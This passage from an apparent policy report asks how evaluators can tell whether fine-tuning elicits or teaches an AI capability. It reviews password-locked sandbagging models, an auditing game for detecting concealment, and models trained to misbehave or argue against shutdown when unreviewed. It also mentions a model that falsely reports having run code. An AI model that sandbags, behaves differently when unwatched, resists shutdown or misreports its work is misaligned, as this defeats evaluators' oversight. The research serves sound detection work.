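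### How small a change to the weights is enough

Another approach is to limit how much the evaluator can put into the model by training only a few of its parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If full fine-tuning took a model from 20 tasks to 60, recovering half the gap would bring it to 40 and recovering 95% would bring it to 58.

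A hundred 32-bit parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. The evaluator can't have added more than that, whatever the training method and however long the training lasted. If 400 bytes take a model halfway to its best score on a varied set of difficult tasks, most of what it needs was very probably already in the original weights.

The argument gets weaker as the number of parameters grows. Ten thousand parameters can hold 40,000 bytes, enough for a manual of more than 6,000 words. The four-digit code would fit into a single parameter, so even the strictest limit can't rule out that an evaluator taught the model one decisive fact. The limit works best against the claim that an evaluator taught the model a large set of skills.

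If training 100 parameters achieves nothing, the model may still have the ability, because those parameters may have been badly placed to bring it out. The experiments give upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, and the researchers describe their results only as "a potential route" to separating elicitation from teaching.

Donoway and colleagues report a related pattern in low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters. It starts to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter when it elicits an ability, but only above about 1 bit when it teaches one. For an adaptation with 65,536 parameters, that would be roughly 650 to 6,500 bits for eliciting and more than 65,000 for teaching. The researchers don't yet have a theory that explains these thresholds, so writing them into a regulation would be unwise.

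### How often the supplied model already succeeds

An evaluator can also look for traces of the ability before any training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget. They call training elicitation if it makes those behaviours more likely, and capability creation, which is close to teaching, if it brings new behaviours within reach. The budget limit is essential because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including a perfect solution to a problem it doesn't understand.

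Li and Liu describe four regimes. In "demonstration-covered elicitation", the model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, and training makes it more consistent. In "tail reweighting", the behaviour is rare but appears if the model gets enough attempts. In "barrier-crossing discovery", the behaviour requires a series of unlikely steps that ordinary attempts almost never complete, so the model needs help from search, tools or a program that checks its progress. In the "unsupported" regime, the model cannot produce the behaviour at all, and training has nothing to strengthen until someone supplies new information.

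Tail reweighting is the easiest to mistake for teaching, because the improvement can be sudden. Li and Liu show why with a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

Here p(y) is the probability of a response y before training, q(y) is its probability afterwards, and R(y) is its reward. The penalty has strength β, and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

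If a model completes a task once in 1,000 attempts and is trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a β of 0.2 multiplies its odds of success by exp(5), or about 148. It then succeeds about 13% of the time. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the success rate is about 96%. Training has then made a rare success the usual result, although the model could already do everything it now does.

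An evaluator could have found this ability without fine-tuning, because the supplied model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 5,000 attempts. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-4o could solve 95% of the company's coding interview problems with 100 tries at each. Repeated attempts are an attractive check in a legal setting because nobody can say that the evaluator altered the model.

But the result depends on the sampling budget. With 100 attempts instead of 5,000, the evaluator would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a success, and would probably conclude that the behaviour was out of reach. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the budget, the sampling method and the way of judging success, and that there is no single correct way to estimate it. Their formula doesn't set a boundary either, because a small enough β turns any probability above zero into near-certainty.

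A model is more likely to succeed by luck when it gets more attempts. Given 10,000 attempts, a model that guesses at random will probably find the four-digit code. The evaluator should therefore check whether the model still succeeds when the task changes slightly, as in the addition example, before treating a success as evidence of ability.

Elicited and taught capability are harder to tell apart on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will finish about once in a million attempts, so repeated sampling would find nothing. If the evaluator instead saves the model's progress after each correct step and retries only the steps that fail, the model will finish after about 40 tries at individual steps. Li and Liu would put this closer to creation, because the search and the checking changed what the model could reach. A regulator could reply that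 the model carried out every step itself. The developer could answer that the model needed somebody to tell it which steps were right. For an autonomy test the developer has a point, since noticing one's own mistakes is a large part of working without help.

### A boundary on a continuous scale

None of these measures shows where elicitation ends. A legislature could still choose a number, such as 1,000 bits or 5,000 attempts, as it does when it sets a speed limit, and the law can accept arbitrary limits. But a limit whose effect depends on the evaluator's learning rate is much harder to defend, so it would mean little unless the regulations also fixed the procedure.

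Even with a fixed procedure, an evaluator may not be able to divide an increase between two causes. Suppose a model completes 20 tasks as supplied and 60 after training that both corrects its format and teaches it some new commands. Correcting the format alone would have raised the score to 30, and teaching the commands alone would have raised it to 25. The total gain is larger than the sum of these separate gains because many tasks need both. Elicitation accounts for 10 of the 40 extra tasks if the evaluator counts the format first, and for 35 if it is counted last.

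For a law on concealed capability, 30 is the fairer score because it reflects what the model could do without new knowledge. But an evaluator can find that score only by training the model on format and commands separately, and ordinary demonstrations teach both at once. The evaluator doesn't need to separate them if the law concerns reachable capability.

It is also easier to show that fine-tuning elicited an ability than that it taught one. If a supplied model occasionally completes varied tasks, and a tiny change to its weights makes it do so reliably, it is hard to argue that the evaluator created the ability. The opposite findings are much weaker evidence that the evaluator did, because a model that withholds an ability on every attempt will fail 5,000 times out of 5,000, just like a model that never had it.

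## Concealed capability and what fine-tuning recovers

Researchers can tell a failed method from a missing ability by building a model with a known hidden ability, trying the method on it, and comparing the score it reaches with the score they know is possible.

Most of these experiments use password-locked models. The builders train such a model to perform well when the prompt contains a particular password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They can then use the password to measure what the model can do, while the evaluators have to test it without the password.

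### What a few demonstrations recover

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four kinds of task: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice questions. They counted a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. In a translation test, a prompt containing a French-English dictionary would not be reasonable, because it supplies the ability.

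On the tasks with long written answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice demonstration teaches the model less than a full worked answer and is easier to memorise. One example can be enough because the locked model already contains both ways of answering, so the training only has to change which one it uses by default.

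The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Even good demonstrations fell short on the code explanations, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. An autonomy test with mediocre demonstrations could therefore miss much of what a model conceals.

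The researchers also trained models on 512 demonstrations from only one area of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, and tested them on the rest. The models recovered as much capability as after training on every area. With multiple-choice questions, the results depended on the subject. A model locked on both code and maths improved on both after training on only one of them. This happened even when each domain had its own password, although those locks were less effective to begin with.

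Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on 64 of its best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations. It did much worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so produced few correct answers to reinforce. It helped to train the model on a few demonstrations first, even ones of middling quality.

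One objection to these experiments is that the builders hid the abilities by fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning might easily undo the change. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models that learned the lock during their original training. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, which was still a small number. But some of the locks seem fragile. On two of the four main tasks, training the locked model on a few of the weak model's answers raised its score slightly, although those answers were no better than the ones it already gave.

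### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

If prompting recovered as much hidden ability as fine-tuning, an evaluator could avoid the dispute over changed weights. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on ordinary password-locked models and on models with added training to make the hidden ability harder to recover. This training changes a model's internal processing as well as its answers.

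On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the harder kind. Hofstätter and colleagues conclude that evaluators should fine-tune if they can, though combining methods also helped. The coding result is more relevant to an autonomy test because agents do much of their work by writing commands and programs. A prompting method that works on multiple-choice questions may fail on such tasks.

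### The auditing game

The researchers in these two studies knew which models were hiding something, but an evaluator running a legal test would not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic trial run by the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

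The red team had trained two of the five models to sandbag by imitating a smaller model unless they received a password. Cedar underperformed on most tasks, but Oak did so only on hacking puzzles, in which an agent uses a computer's command line to find a hidden piece of text. The other three models were not sandbagging but had unusual traits. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic. Yew was a small model padded with 300 layers that did nothing, so its scores were low for its apparent size. The blue team could compare each model with a small reference model that they knew was not sandbagging.

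In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal signals, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Prompting misled them badly because honest models sometimes improved as much as sandbagging ones, even after unrelated prompts.

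In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Their main method was on-distribution training, which uses examples of the same kind as the test tasks. For each test, they took one correct demonstration from a stronger model and trained on it up to 64 times. They now classified two of the five models correctly, catching Cedar and clearing Maple. But they also became less suspicious of Oak, which they had flagged in the first phase. They ran out of time to train any model on the hacking puzzles, or to train Yew at all. Later analysis suggests they would probably have classified both Oak and Yew correctly if they had done this training.

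The scores, some of which come from after the game, show how much one demonstration could do:

| Model | Test | As supplied | With password | After one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagging) | Reasoning questions | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar (sandbagging) | Hacking puzzles | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Cedar (sandbagging) | Science questions | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Oak (sandbagging) | Hacking puzzles | 28% | 41% | 64% |
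| Baobab (honest) | Science questions | 55% | – | 65% |
| Baobab (honest) | Tic-tac-toe | 28% | – | 98% |
| Maple (honest) | Tic-tac-toe | 5% | – | 59% |
| Yew (honest) | Science questions | 26% | – | 35% |

Training on one demonstration of the test task recovered everything that the two sandbagging models had hidden. The scores after training are probably a little too high, because the researchers tested several versions from each training run and kept the one that did best on the test itself. But this selection is unlikely to explain gains as large as Cedar's and Oak's on the hacking puzzles. The people running a legal test would have to use separate development tasks to choose the version.

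Training on tasks other than the test tasks worked for Cedar but not for Oak. One demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's score by 17 percentage points on the hacking puzzles and 41 on tic-tac-toe. A demonstration of a reasoning question raised Oak's score on reasoning questions by 7 points but didn't change its score on the hacking puzzles, probably because Oak was already trying on the reasoning questions and the training had no concealment to correct. Greenblatt and colleagues' success with narrow demonstrations doesn't contradict this, since their models were underperforming in the domain used for training. The difference matters when deciding how far the training tasks for a legal test should be from the test tasks.

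The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had recovered hidden ability in earlier studies. This training recovered none here, and most scores fell.

### Recovering an ability without proving concealment

The blue team could remove the sandbagging far more reliably than they could identify it. An evaluator can remove it by training every model the same way and using the new scores, without deciding which models were hiding something. Proving concealment is harder because the evaluator has to rule out innocent causes for a gain, and honest models also gained from the training.

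The gain on tic-tac-toe is the easiest to explain without concealment. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Baobab's rise from 28% to 98% therefore came mostly from learning the answer, like the agent that learns a four-digit code from its training data. Baobab's 10-point gain on science questions is harder to explain. The training may have brought out ability that the usual prompt didn't elicit, even though nobody had hidden it.

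Excluding tic-tac-toe, no honest model gained more than 10 points on any test, while the two sandbagging models gained at least 17 on every test where they had hidden 10 points or more. A 15-point cutoff would have separated these two sets of results without error. But a working cutoff is easy to find once the answers are known, and on tic-tac-toe this one would have wrongly flagged two honest models. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, including those from a practice game, and one blue team, so they couldn't estimate how often such a rule would be wrong.

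Even when a model is sandbagging, the gain from fine-tuning can overstate how much it was hiding. Oak gained 36 points on the hacking puzzles, but the password raised its score by only 13. The model the red team made Oak from scored 57% on the same puzzles, and 63% after training on one demonstration. The red team had probably damaged some of Oak's ability by accident, and the demonstration probably repaired that damage as well as removing the concealment. Oak's final score of 64% is still a good estimate of what it could do with a little help.

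Proof of concealment is unnecessary if a statute uses the score only to decide whether a model needs a licence, but it is necessary if the statute punishes developers for sandbagging. A gain from fine-tuning would be weak evidence of concealment by itself. Even proof that a model was sandbagging would not show that its developer intended it. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could cause sandbagging by mistake, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only hiding it.

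### How real concealment might differ

Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models specifically to do well on the test tasks before hiding that performance behind a password, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. A real model's hidden ability might be less practised. A password lock is also a simple rule, whereas a real model's reasons for hiding an ability might vary with the situation, and the model might resist the fine-tuning. Researchers still depend on artificial cases. For example, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests a new method on the same two kinds of locked model that Hofstätter and colleagues used.

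The experiments also covered a narrow range of models and tasks. Cedar and Oak both came from one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and Greenblatt and colleagues used much smaller ones. Nearly all the tasks were short and had clear right answers. The hacking puzzles are the closest to an autonomy test, but finding a hidden piece of text is much simpler than running a server for a day. For open-ended work, it may be impossible to produce a perfect demonstration. Taylor and colleagues also warn that many newer models reason in a style of their own, which training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt. Fine-tuning might then lower the score of a model that was not hiding any capability.

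### Training only part of the model

A newer method tries to detect hidden behaviours by limiting how much a model can learn during fine-tuning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on examples of an unwanted behaviour but updated only 3% to 25% of the parameters in a low-rank adaptation. Within that range, a model that already has the behaviour in hidden form learns to show it much faster than one that doesn't. If too few parameters are updated, neither model learns anything, and if too many are, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears.

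The researchers first built five models that each misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. For example, one ignored obvious dangers in the user's plans, and another argued against being shut down. Each had a matching control model without the hidden behaviour. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart using ten kinds of prompt attack. When they trained 5% of each model's parameters, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did.

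Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes falsely reports having run code, though ordinary test prompts don't reveal this. After the researchers trained 5% of the model's weights, it showed this behaviour at 64% of the level it reached when they trained all of them. The figure was zero for two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. These results partly answer the worry about artificial concealment.

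But the method detects behaviours rather than abilities. All the models could already pretend to have run code or lash out at a user, and differed only in how readily they did it. The method might show that a model habitually gives up on tests, which would be better evidence of sandbagging than a rise in the score, but it can't show that a model knows how to administer a server.

The nearest behaviour in the experiments was laziness, in which a model completed about 25% to 60% of a list of items and then stopped. The method had more trouble with this than with any other behaviour. When the researchers trained 5% of the numbers, all five models struggled to learn it, including the one that was already lazy. Training 10% to 50% could separate the lazy model from its control, but that control differed from it only in the hidden behaviour, and an evaluator testing a company's new model would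 rarely have one. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there, so a developer could easily challenge the result in court.

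## Acquired skill and what agentic fine-tuning adds

The experiments on concealment mostly used models whose abilities someone had deliberately hidden. Researchers have also trained many ordinary models on agent trajectories, usually to build better agents rather than to measure them. Their results show how far an evaluator's training might raise an ordinary model's score, and give some evidence about how much of the increase is new skill.

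### Gains on the trained kind of task

In an early example, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to repair software. They collected 2,438 real tasks from 11 open-source Python projects, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt them, and kept 491 trajectories in which the repair passed the project's tests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model, on those trajectories. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from other projects, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

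The training took little compute. The 491 trajectories contain about 9 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model trained on them at most five times. That comes to about 9 × 10^18 operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, or less than ten hours on one H100 chip at typical efficiency. The demonstrations cost more. GPT-4o and Claude needed roughly 6,000 attempts to produce 491 successes, and Pan and colleagues put the usual price at $1 or more per task. A small company could have afforded all of this, and the score was still rising when the demonstrations ran out.

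Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Data Protocol*, used far more data. They converted 13 existing datasets, with 1.3 million trajectories, into a common format and trained on a sample that covered coding, web browsing and tool use. The same Qwen model rose from 10.6% to 36.8% on SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands, the scaffolding that Pan and colleagues had also used, and from 2.2% to 40.3% with different scaffolding, SWE-agent. Before this training, the same weights scored almost five times as high with OpenHands as with SWE-agent, but the final scores were within 4 points of each other, so part of the larger gain was probably just learning to work with SWE-agent.

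Most of the newer studies use Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports that training on 15,300 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score from 3.4% to 24.3%. Training the same model on a rival dataset with 32 times as many trajectories raised its score only 3 points higher, whereas *Terminal-World* (2026) reached 31.5% with 5,700. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) started from a much better agent, Qwen3.5-27B, and gained 11.2 points from 32,000 training records.

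*SETA* (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. The small Qwen3-8B's score rose from 3.6% to 12%, but the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose only from 40% to 43%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

| Study | Model | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% | 20.6% |
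| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Sample from 1.3 million trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | 10.6% | 36.8% |
| *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* | Qwen3-32B | 15,300 trajectories | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.4% | 24.3% |
| *Terminal-Universe* | Qwen3.5-27B | 32,000 records | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% | 52.8% |
| *SETA* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Reinforcement learning | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40% | 43% |

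The models that were already good agents gained least. The studies differ too much for the table to prove that higher starting scores caused the smaller gains, but a similar pattern appears within single studies. On operating-system tasks, Song and colleagues' smallest model rose from 3.5% to 27.1%, while their largest rose only from 27.8% to 34.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, where both models started low, the largest gained more. So the starting score seems to matter more than model size.

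### Gains on other kinds of task

An evaluator who trains a model on one kind of task should expect it to improve much less on other kinds. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, using five simulated environments: online shopping, answering questions with a search engine, crafting objects in a text game, household chores, and moving around a grid. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. On average, it gained 41 points in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points in the others.

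The training carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment. A model trained only on easy shopping tasks went from 17.4% to 77.5% on hard ones. It learned skills that applied across the shopping environment but helped little in other environments.

The average of 3.4 points also combines large gains and losses. Training on search questions raised the shopping score by 18 points, probably because both environments reward precise queries. Training on the grid lowered the shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. The grid environment lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model learned to depend on that list. An evaluator who fine-tunes on the wrong tasks could therefore mistake a capable agent for a harmless one.

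Song and colleagues found the same danger when training on demonstrations. On GAIA, a test of general research questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.3% before training and 0.6% after training on one agent dataset. Training on the full mixture of 13 datasets instead gave a score of 9.1%. None of the datasets came from GAIA, so this gain of 1.8 percentage points is the study's best evidence on an unfamiliar kind of task, but it is far smaller than the gains on software repair.

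Other results show transfer between more similar tasks. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that training a model only to reconstruct scientific workflows improved its scores on general terminal tests. The subject changed, but the model was still typing commands into a terminal. The *Terminal-World* model did at least as well as a rival on five tests outside the terminal, but the rival also had agent training, so the comparison doesn't show how much either gained over the original model.

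The training environment affects how far a skill transfers. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports better transfer from environments that give the agent a lot of information and require complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent saw during training also helped, presumably because the agent had to learn what to ignore.

The gap between 41 points and 3.4 suggests that most of what Xi and colleagues' models learned was specific to one environment. If agentic fine-tuning mainly activated a general ability to work alone, it should help in every environment. This learning could still be shallow. The household simulator returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so a model that doesn't know the accepted wording will fail at chores it could otherwise plan.

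### Failures that disappear and failures that remain

Pan and colleagues counted two common failures, getting stuck in a loop (repeating the same action three times in a row) and finishing without changing any code. Their 7-billion-parameter model looped on 39.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks before training and 21.0% afterwards. Their 14-billion-parameter model left the code unchanged on 44.9% of tasks before training and 14.5% afterwards.

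A drop in these failures did not always lead to correct repairs. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 16.4% of tasks, up from 4.0%, but it also made a wrong repair on 69%, up from 51%. Training had mostly led it to attempt repairs that failed, where before it had made none. The 32-billion-parameter model looped only slightly less than before and left the code unchanged slightly more often, yet it solved almost three times as many tasks, so it must have become better at finding or repairing the fault.

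Other failures persist after training. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort their trained agents' failed attempts into eight types. Overconfidence, in which an agent settles on an answer and ignores evidence against it, accounted for more than 10% of failures in every environment. On search questions, guessing or inventing an answer accounted for more than 20%, even for agents trained on such questions. In the shopping environment, losing track of earlier information accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere.

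Looping can also come back when the environment changes. An agent trained on household chores kept sending a search engine nearly identical queries and getting the same results. The agent trained on search questions started just as badly, but made its queries more specific until it found the answer. This ability to recover is probably more important for an autonomy test than tidy commands, and fine-tuning on one kind of task doesn't reliably provide it.

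### Whether reinforcement learning creates new ability

Demonstrations can teach a model something new because they contain another agent's work. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model learns from its own attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should, given enough attempts, solve everything the trained model can.

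Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this on maths problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports that the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more with hundreds of attempts. On two maths tests, with up to 1,024 attempts, the trained model could solve only 0% to 1% of the problems that made up each test without the original model also being able to solve them. On this evidence, nearly everything the trained models could do was already within the original models' accessible support.

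The ProRL project replied in 2025 that the training had been too short, and reported that prolonged training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. Some later work supports the idea that the training method matters. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 points on average, while a curriculum aimed at problems on the edge of the model's ability raised it by 9.8 points.

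An unchanged total can also result from gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during ordinary training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that training can eliminate correct answers that the original model gave only occasionally. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems while the total number it solves within 256 attempts falls. However, the original model may already have been able to solve those new problems on very rare occasions, and training may only have made success more common.

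The newest large comparison supports Yue and colleagues. Yang compared each of 20 published models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning model it was made from, on physics and maths problems. Yang divided each gain into "finishing" (giving an answer before running out of tokens), "reliability" (being right more often after finishing) and "reach" (solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse). The average physics gain was 4.6 points, of which finishing contributed 1.7, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Reach was at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets. For ProRL v2, a successor to the model behind the 2025 reply, finishing accounted for the whole physics gain.

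Yang also examined 121 physics problems that only the trained model had appeared to solve. The original models solved 87 of them when they had 56 more attempts. Another 22 successes did not recur when Yang ran the models again, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer, which left three of the 121 problems.

None of these problems required an agent to act. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that agents are different because each action can depend on what the last one uncovered. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on 100 questions that needed two searches, with the second depending on the first. Within 64 attempts at each question, the original model answered 77 and the trained model answered 81. The trained model answered five questions that the original had not, and failed on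 one that the original had answered.

This is weak evidence for what Zhai and colleagues call a real expansion of ability. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. On maths problems, which the training did not include, the same model gained three and lost three. The trained agent also scored slightly lower on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), so a test that scores one attempt would have shown no gain. Zhai and colleagues attribute the expansion to a change in how often the model uses strategies it already had.

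The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A third version of the model, trained on 200 expert demonstrations for the same training problems, answered only 73 of the 100 questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning answered nine questions that this version could not, and failed only one that this version answered. Imitation had also reduced the variety of the model's searches, from about 40 different sequences per question to 15, so training on demonstrations can remove abilities as well as add them.

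### METR's study of post-training enhancements

METR tried to measure the effect of a developer's own agent training in a study of post-training enhancements (METR, 2024). The 195 tasks included repairing servers, building web services and answering research questions. With the same simple scaffolding, the raw pre-trained GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 version completed 30%. OpenAI's further training improved performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did.

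METR then tried to improve the June version by writing better prompts and tools and by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions. At each step, the agent proposed eight actions and the second copy chose one. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently.

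The 8 points are a poor guide to what an evaluator's fine-tuning could add. METR never trained the acting model on demonstrations, and it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface. In its later summary, METR thought people with access to the weights could probably do considerably better. The measured gap between the raw model and the June version may be too large, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The broad pattern still agrees with the newer results, in which the strongest agents gained between 3 and 11 points.

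### How much of the gain is elicitation

Nobody has divided an agent's gain from fine-tuning into elicited and taught ability in a way that would settle a legal dispute. For reinforcement learning on physics problems, Yang's average suggests that about 93% of the gain was existing ability, if solving a problem counts as new ability only when the original model fails all eight attempts. That figure is the best available, but it may not apply to agents, because they face longer tasks and get feedback as they work.

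In the *SETA* experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash could solve 54% of the tasks within five attempts before training. After training, it solved 43% on the first attempt, a gain of 3 points. The training may only have made the model slightly more reliable at tasks it could already solve. But the share solved within five attempts also rose, to 58%, so the model may have learned to solve some new tasks too.

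When a model learns from a stronger model's demonstrations, it is harder to separate newly taught skill from skill it already had. On another set of 300 repair tasks, fine-tuning raised the score of Pan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model from 3.0% to 15.3%. But the original model scored 19.0% with scaffolding that led it through fixed stages, such as finding the faulty code and then editing it. It could evidently repair at least that many faults without further training, so it is hard to argue that the demonstrations taught it to program. They may still have taught it to plan the work for itself, since the fixed-stage scaffolding did much of the planning. An autonomy test is supposed to measure that ability to plan.

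Most of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning can reasonably be called elicitation, but there is no defensible percentage for training on a stronger model's demonstrations. The share depends heavily on what the developer has already done. A model with no agent training can improve in many ways at once, including command format, persistence, planning and some facts about the tools, and the rise in its score doesn't separate them. A model that already works well as an agent has usually got past the simple obstacles, so it gains less. Because it already succeeds fairly often, repeated attempts can show whether the remaining gain is more than improved reliability.

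This also gives an evaluator a rough idea of what to expect. Song and colleagues' largest model started at 28% on operating-system tasks and gained 7 points from extensive fine-tuning. Cedar and Oak, the sandbagging models in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, started at about 30% on the hacking puzzles and gained 28 and 36 points from a single demonstration. The tests differed, and a few models are not enough to establish a normal range. But if a developer has already trained its model as an agent and a little more training still doubles the score, the evaluator should check whether the model was concealing its ability and whether the demonstrations gave away the answers.

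## Acceptable training data and amounts of training

A regulation could prevent many of these disputes by stating in advance what evaluators may train a model on and how much training they may do. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines are still the most detailed public procedure. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI testing bodies, mostly excludes agents and refers readers to METR's protocol and three other works (NAAIMES, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that covers leaks of test data into training. But the techniques it lists are prompts, tools and scaffolding, so it doesn't help an evaluator decide which demonstrations are fair to train on.

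### METR's three classes of failure

METR's procedure begins with basic fine-tuning to make the model better at following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal over many steps (general agency). Evaluators also give the model the best scaffolding available. The model should then be no worse at these basics than models of the previous generation. The evaluators next run it on development tasks, read the records of its failures and sort the failures into three classes.

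A spurious failure is easy to fix and has little to do with the model's ability. For example, an agent might do half the job and suggest that somebody else finish it. The fix must be small and work on nearly any set of tasks. An attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot the mistake, and the mistake should recur in the same direction. Evaluators may fix spurious failures even on the test tasks. They can correct the fault and run the task again, patch the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success.

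Real failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators may try to remove them by training the model on the development tasks, but must accept any that remain on the test tasks.

In a trade-off, fixing a failure on one task could hurt performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes, but checking less would cause more mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators can either treat a trade-off as spurious and fix it during the test, or work on it before the test and accept what is left. They can stop once they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with the other major types, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing.

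The guidelines apply the same distinction to missing facts. If the model doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, the failure is spurious, because one note in the prompt would help on every task. If it lacks a fact that matters for only one task, such as the four-digit code in the earlier example, the failure is real and the evaluator isn't allowed to supply the fact during the test.

These rules would need to be stricter for a legal test. Suppose the threshold is 50 tasks out of 100, and a model completes 46 but stops to ask for permission on another 10. If the evaluators count those 10 as successes, the model scores 56. If they train it not to stop and run the 10 tasks again, it might complete only three of them and score 49. Evaluators cannot know whether the model would have finished those tasks without running them again, so a legal test should always require the second run.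 An independent reviewer should also check how the evaluators classified each failure, as the guidelines suggest.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave differently in practice. METR warns that the method can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. It can also underestimate one, because some limitations that are easy to fix never show up as a specific mistake.

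### Five kinds of training data

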